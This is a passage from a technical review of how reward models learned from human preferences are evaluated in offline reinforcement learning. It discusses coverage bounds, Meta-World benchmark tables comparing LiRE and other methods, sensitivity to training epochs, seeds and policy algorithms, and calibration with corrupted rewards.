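The bound above uses the error at each step, but preference labels compare totals. In June 2026, Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, analysed learning from such labels. Their proofs rest on an inequality for trajectories of $H$ steps without discounting:

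$$\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} e(s_h,a_h)\right]\right)^2 \le H\,C_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\left(\sum_{h=1}^{H} e(s_h,a_h)\right)^2\right]$$

The left side is the squared error in the predicted return of a policy $\pi$. On the right, $\mu$ is the policy that produced the recordings, and $C_\pi$ is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often $\pi$ visits the pair to how often $\mu$ does. The reward model's errors on the recordings enter only through their total over each trajectory. If the model credits a robot's grasp one step late, it makes two errors, but they cancel in the total and add nothing to the right side.

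The bound also requires less coverage than one based on whole trajectories. Suppose a task needs ten correct two-way choices in a row, and the correct action appears in half the recordings at each choice. The best policy takes each correct action twice as often as it appears in the recordings, so $C_\pi = 2$ and the factor $H\,C_\pi$ is 20. A bound based on whole trajectories would have a factor of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, because only one recording in 1,024 contains all ten correct actions.

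Kang and Oh's guarantee depends on this larger kind of coverage. Ren and Xie's guarantee for preferences needs only step-by-step coverage if the true reward is a sum over steps and the networks can represent the necessary functions. Ren and Xie's result therefore gives some theoretical support for learning from replay data in which the good steps are scattered over many failed episodes.

Ren and Xie also show that, with only one number per trajectory, coming within $\varepsilon$ of the best return can take a number of labelled trajectories proportional to $H^4/\varepsilon^2$. When the recordings include the reward at every step, the corresponding lower bound is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. Their hard case is a deterministic chain with one state per step and two actions, where there is nothing to explore and coverage is good. A poor policy there points to a lack of reward information, but most benchmark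 tasks don't isolate the cause as clearly.

These guarantees are too loose to certify a reward model in practice. If learned and true returns have a correlation of $\rho$ across the recorded trajectories, the mean squared error after the best rescaling is $1-\rho^2$ times the variance of the true returns. With $H = 500$ and $C_\pi = 2$, the inequality allows the model's estimate of a policy's return to be off by about 4.5 standard deviations of the recorded returns even at $\rho = 0.99$, and only an experiment can show whether the actual error is smaller.

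### Passing the wrong-reward test is not enough

Choi and colleagues compared several methods on their medium-replay datasets, all of which are sensitive to the reward when the policy is trained with IQL. The table shows the success rates (%) of IQL policies trained with five ways of learning a reward from 500 labels. Preference Transformer replaces the ordinary network with one that takes the whole segment as input, so a step's reward can depend on earlier steps. SeqRank compares each new segment with the previous one, which produces short ranked lists.

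| Task | Zero reward | Ordinary model | Preference Transformer | OPRL | SeqRank | LiRE | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button from above | 12.1 | 9.6 | 22.9 | 12.1 | 17.6 | 67.2 | 88.3 |
| Close a box | 0.5 | 10.3 | 0.3 | 4.7 | 13.2 | 51.5 | 93.4 |
| Turn a dial | 16.1 | 50.2 | 68.7 | 54.3 | 65.6 | 79.1 | 75.4 |
| Sweep an object off the table | 0.2 | 79.8 | 43.1 | 94.1 | 83.4 | 77.5 | 98.3 |
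| Press a button behind a wall | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 79.1 | 56.3 |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 24.7 | 24.8 | 20.5 | 25.9 | 25.7 | 49.1 | 78.8 |
| Open a drawer | 25.7 | 98.1 | 88.7 | 94.1 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 100.0 |
| Pull a lever | 1.3 | 50.5 | 82.4 | 54.7 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 98.5 |

The drawer task passes the wrong-reward test easily, but four of the five methods score between 94 and 100, so it hardly separates them.

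Sweeping an object into a hole has the opposite problem. Every method except LiRE scores within about four points of the score from a reward of zero, so the task cannot rank those four methods either. On three of the eight tasks, the ordinary reward model does no better than a reward of zero. Closing a box is more useful because the ordinary model scores 10.3, LiRE 51.5 and the true reward 93.4, which leaves room for other methods to score in between.

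Choi and colleagues conclude that four established methods (Preference Transformer, OPRL, DPPO and IPL) are rarely better than the ordinary model on these data. There are 32 comparisons across the eight tasks with 500 labels. The established method scores more than 10 points higher than the ordinary model in five of them and more than 10 points lower in nine. Most earlier papers had tested their methods mainly on D4RL, where a better reward often cannot raise the score.

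But the ordinary model's score is uncertain. When Kang and Oh trained it again on the same datasets with 500 labels, it closed the box in 29.1 per cent of trials instead of 10.3 and pulled the lever in 79.3 per cent instead of 50.5. The established methods beat these newer scores by more than 10 points in only two of the 32 comparisons. LiRE's lead on the box task also shrinks from 41 to 22 points.

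### How long the reward model trains

Choi and colleagues trained their reward models for 300 epochs in the main comparison and for 5,000 in an appendix. The next table shows the effect on the ordinary model and LiRE, again with 500 labels.

| Task | Ordinary, 300 epochs | Ordinary, 5,000 | LiRE, 300 epochs | LiRE, 5,000 | LiRE's lead, 300 | LiRE's lead, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull a lever | 50.5 | 75.9 | 95.7 | 83.4 | 45.1 | 7.5 |
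| Press a button behind a wall | 0.1 | 25.4 | 79.1 | 77.3 | 79.0 | 51.9 |
| Press a button from above | 9.6 | 32.9 | 67.2 | 77.3 | 57.6 | 44.4 |
| Close a box | 10.3 | 31.8 | 51.5 | 76.6 | 41.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of all eight tasks | 40.4 | 56.7 | 74.8 | 81.0 | 34.4 | 24.3 |

Longer training raises the ordinary model's average by 16 points without any new labels. On the lever task, it removes most of LiRE's lead, partly because LiRE gets worse. On the box task, both methods improve and the lead grows slightly. In the published table, LiRE has the same mean and spread on both button tasks at 5,000 epochs, so one of those entries may be a copying error.

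The number of epochs also changes which part of LiRE appears to help most. Averaged over the eight tasks at 300 epochs, the ranked list alone improves on the ordinary model by 5 points, and the linear score function adds another 29. At 5,000 epochs, the list adds 18 points and the linear function only 6. Much of the linear function's benefit may therefore come from making the network learn faster, but a researcher who looked only at the short runs would conclude that the function matters more than the list.

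### When a learned reward beats the true one

LiRE's policies press the button behind a wall in 79.1 per cent of trials, compared with 56.3 per cent for policies trained on the true reward. An evaluator might measure a reward model by how much of the gap it closes between the score of policies trained on zero reward and the score of those trained on the true reward. LiRE closes 142 per cent of that gap on this task, so the true-reward score is a reference point and not an upper limit.

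This doesn't contradict the bound, which applies to the true return and an exact algorithm. The score here is the success rate, but Meta-World's true reward also gives credit for partial progress, so the policy with the highest return doesn't necessarily succeed most often. IQL is also approximate, and it may learn more easily from a reward that ranks policies slightly wrongly.

LiRE's linear score function may help in this way. According to Choi and colleagues, it has the same effect as taking the exponential of the reward the usual method would learn. Learned values of 1, 2 and 3 would become about 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, which makes the difference between good and very good behaviour much larger than that between poor and fair. The linear function alone isn't enough on this task, since it raises the ordinary model only to 8.3 per cent at 300 epochs.

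In Shin and colleagues' kitchen experiment, one learned reward scored 158.8 on a scale where the true reward scores 100. They cite other work in which rewards learned from preferences outperformed the true ones. Such a result is useful to someone who wants a working robot, but it doesn't show that the reward model is accurate.

### The policy algorithm and the recordings

Kang and Oh's results show how much the policy algorithm can affect a score. Their APPO method uses the same kind of reward model as the ordinary method, which trains the policy with IQL, but it trains the policy differently. With 500 labels, IQL swept the object off the table in 87.0 per cent of trials and APPO in only 26.8. When the task was to press a button behind a wall, IQL succeeded in 0.3 per cent of trials and APPO in 64.3. Their average ranks over 16 combinations of task and label budget were close, at 2.1 for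 APPO and 2.3 for IQL, where 1 is best.

The APPO result for the wall task suggests that the reward model had learned something useful, even though the IQL result alone would have made it look worthless. However, APPO's bias towards the recorded actions may explain part of its success.

In Shin and colleagues' experiments, changing the policy algorithm changed which method of choosing comparisons looked best. The table shows results for five methods on two tasks. Accuracy is the percentage of new pairs that the reward model ordered correctly after ten rounds of queries. The other columns are policy scores, scaled so that a policy trained on the true reward scores 100 and a random policy scores 0.

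| How the learner chose its queries | Maze2D medium: accuracy | AWR | CQL | Flow merge: accuracy | AWR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 68.6 | 71.6 | 41.1 | 84.1 | 110.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 78.3 | 86.4 | 33.1 | 88.1 | 89.0 |
| Ensemble information gain | 82.4 | 71.0 | 115.4 | 86.1 | 92.1 |
| Dropout disagreement | 79.5 | 52.6 | 1.6 | 88.4 | 86.2 |
| Dropout information gain | 75.6 | 44.4 | 34.5 | 89.3 | 84.2 |

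In the medium maze, ensemble disagreement scored highest with AWR, but information gain scored highest with CQL, by more than 70 points. In the smaller maze, ensemble disagreement came first with AWR, at 93.5, and last with CQL, at 54.8. Reward model training ends before policy training begins in this pipeline, so the choice between AWR and CQL cannot have affected the quality of any reward model. These changes in ranking must come from the policy stage or from chance.

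Shin and colleagues suggest that dropout works better with CQL and ensembles with AWR. The medium maze doesn't fit that pattern, because the best CQL policy there used an ensemble and the worst used dropout. With three seeds, it is hard to tell a real interaction from noise.

The choice of recordings can also reverse the ranking of two methods. On Choi and colleagues' replay data for closing a box, LiRE beat DPPO by 51.5 to 10.2 per cent, but on their medium-expert data for the same task, DPPO beat LiRE by 41.0 to 25.3 per cent. DPPO imitates more directly, which may help when some of the recordings are demonstrations. Neither result alone is enough to show which method learns more from the preferences.

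### How many seeds

Choi and colleagues report that LiRE succeeds at closing the box 51.5 per cent of the time, with a spread of 18.5. This spread evidently covers 30 policies, the last five from each of six seeds. Elsewhere they report a mean of 0.07 per cent with a spread of 0.36, which is what 30 policies would produce if one succeeded once in 50 episodes and the rest never succeeded.

Policies from the same run tend to be similar, so the 30 policies are not 30 independent results. If the five from each run were nearly identical, a 95 per cent confidence interval for LiRE would be about 30 to 73 per cent. The ordinary model's 10.3 per cent would still be clearly lower. But OPRL with a linear score function averaged 47.3 per cent on this task with a spread of 39.7, and the data are not enough to tell whether it differs from LiRE.

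With fewer seeds, one unusual run can account for much of an apparent advantage, so even the way of averaging matters. Shin and colleagues also report interquartile means, which give the middle of their three seeds two-thirds of the weight. With this average, the lead of ensemble disagreement over random queries falls from 14.8 points to 0.8 in the medium maze and from 17.6 to 2.3 on HalfCheetah's random dataset.

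The score also depends on which policy is reported. LiRE scored slightly below the ordinary model at sweeping an object off the table, but Choi and colleagues note that its best policy during training was competitive. Finding that policy requires scoring test runs in the simulator, which a user with only recordings and preferences could not do.

### Measuring the reward model directly

An evaluator can test the reward model on new comparisons without running the policy algorithm. The usual measure is held-out accuracy, the share of new pairs in which the model assigns the higher total reward to the preferred segment.

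Shin and colleagues' results show how far accuracy and policy score can diverge. On the traffic-merging task in the table above, ranking the five reward models by accuracy gives exactly the opposite order to ranking them by AWR score, so the least accurate model produced the best policy. In the medium maze, the two measures are almost unrelated with either algorithm.

The reversal on the traffic task may well be a coincidence. Five items in random order have a 1 in 120 chance of being exactly reversed, and this could have happened on any of several tasks. The differences in raw return are also small. The five policies earned between about 153 and 165, compared with 117 for a random policy, and each figure averages only three seeds.

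Other studies disagree about how a reward model's accuracy relates to policy success. Hwang and colleagues found that the two tracked each other closely across four reward models, whereas Zhou and Biyik obtained similar policy scores from models of very different predictive quality. The models in Hwang and colleagues' study all had low accuracy, and improvements in that range may matter more than improvements at higher accuracy.

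Accuracy also differs from policy score because it counts every pair equally, while the policy depends on whether the model gives the best available behaviour the highest reward. In Choi and colleagues' medium-expert mixture, fewer than 3 per cent of randomly drawn pairs compare two expert recordings of the right task, even counting recordings with other object and goal positions. A model that got all of those pairs wrong could still be more than 97 per cent accurate. Reporting accuracy separately for pairs of poor, fair and good recordings would reveal the problem.

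New pairs from the same recordings can also share the faults of the training pairs. Hwang and colleagues give the example of a robot that should pick up the larger of two boxes. If the large box is red and the small one blue in every comparison, a reward model can fit all the labels by learning to prefer red. In their ManiSkill tasks, they tested accuracy on pairs that resembled the training data and on pairs with the colours swapped. Only the second test can show whether the model learned to prefer size or colour.

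The same idea would expose the fault in the warehouse robot's reward model. An evaluator could simulate a short drive through the pedestrian walkway and check whether the model scores it higher than a drive around the walkway.

Correlation with the true reward reflects the size of differences as well as their order. Choi and colleagues plotted total learned reward against total true reward for segments of the box task, and found a higher correlation for models trained on LiRE's ranked lists than for models trained on independent pairs. However, they used the segments the models had been trained on, so the plots show how well the models fit those segments rather than how well they would score new ones.

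A correlation computed step by step can also be too strict. Terms that cancel over a trajectory lower the correlation but don't change how the reward ranks policies. Comparing total reward over longer stretches reduces this problem.

Developers of language models face a similar question when they choose a reward model by its benchmark accuracy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a reward model picks the good answer from a small set. Accuracy on this benchmark correlated strongly with success at choosing the best of many sampled answers. It predicted the results of reinforcement learning less reliably, which also depended on whether the reward model and the policy came from the same family of models. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer one explanation in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model can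 make training extremely slow if it assigns nearly equal rewards to the answers the policy tends to produce. A less accurate model that spreads its rewards more widely can train a better policy.

### Calibrating the score with graded errors

An evaluator can measure how much policy scores depend on reward quality on a given dataset by adding known amounts of error to the true reward and training a policy on each corrupted version with the same algorithm. Plotting the scores against the amount of error gives a calibration curve. A difference in score suggests a difference in reward quality where the curve is steep, but reward models of different quality will produce similar scores where it is flat.

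The usual wrong rewards don't give a useful curve when mixed with the true one. Let $w$ be a wrong reward and $\lambda$ its share of the mixture:

$$r_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,r + \lambda\,w$$

If $w$ is constant and episodes have a fixed length, the mixture ranks policies exactly as the true reward does until $\lambda$ reaches 1. If $w$ is the negated reward, the mixture equals $(1-2\lambda)\,r$, which ranks policies correctly when $\lambda$ is below 0.5 and in reverse when it is above. Rescaling the rewards to run from 0 to 1, as Choi and colleagues do, then produces one set of training data for every $\lambda$ below 0.5 and another for every $\lambda$ above it. The curve would therefore be a step, even on a dataset that could distinguish many grades of reward.

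Independent random numbers corrupt the reward gradually, but they poorly resemble a real reward model's errors. The output of a network trained on shuffled labels would be a better choice for $w$.

Held-out accuracy is a better horizontal axis than the share $\lambda$, because it can be measured for both corrupted and learned rewards, while a learned reward has no $\lambda$. Suppose that policies trained on corrupted rewards succeed 98 per cent of the time when the reward is 95 per cent accurate, 97 per cent when it is 85 per cent accurate, and 40 per cent when it is 70 per cent accurate. Two learned rewards whose policies succeed 97 and 98 per cent of the time could then differ by 10 points in accuracy, and a few more seeds would do little to tell them apart. If a learned reward with 85 per cent accuracy produced a policy that succeeded only 60 per cent of the time, its errors would be more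 harmful than those in a corrupted reward of the same accuracy, perhaps because they affect the best behaviour.

Choi and colleagues' wrong-reward test supplies only the two ends of such a curve. Their label-noise experiment comes closer to supplying the points between them, since it measures policy success as the share of reversed labels rises from 0 to 30 per cent. But it corrupts the labels instead of the reward, and they plot only policy success. A flat curve could mean that the reward learner was robust to the noise, or that the policy did well despite a worse reward. Measuring the reward model's accuracy at each noise level would separate these explanations without training more policies.
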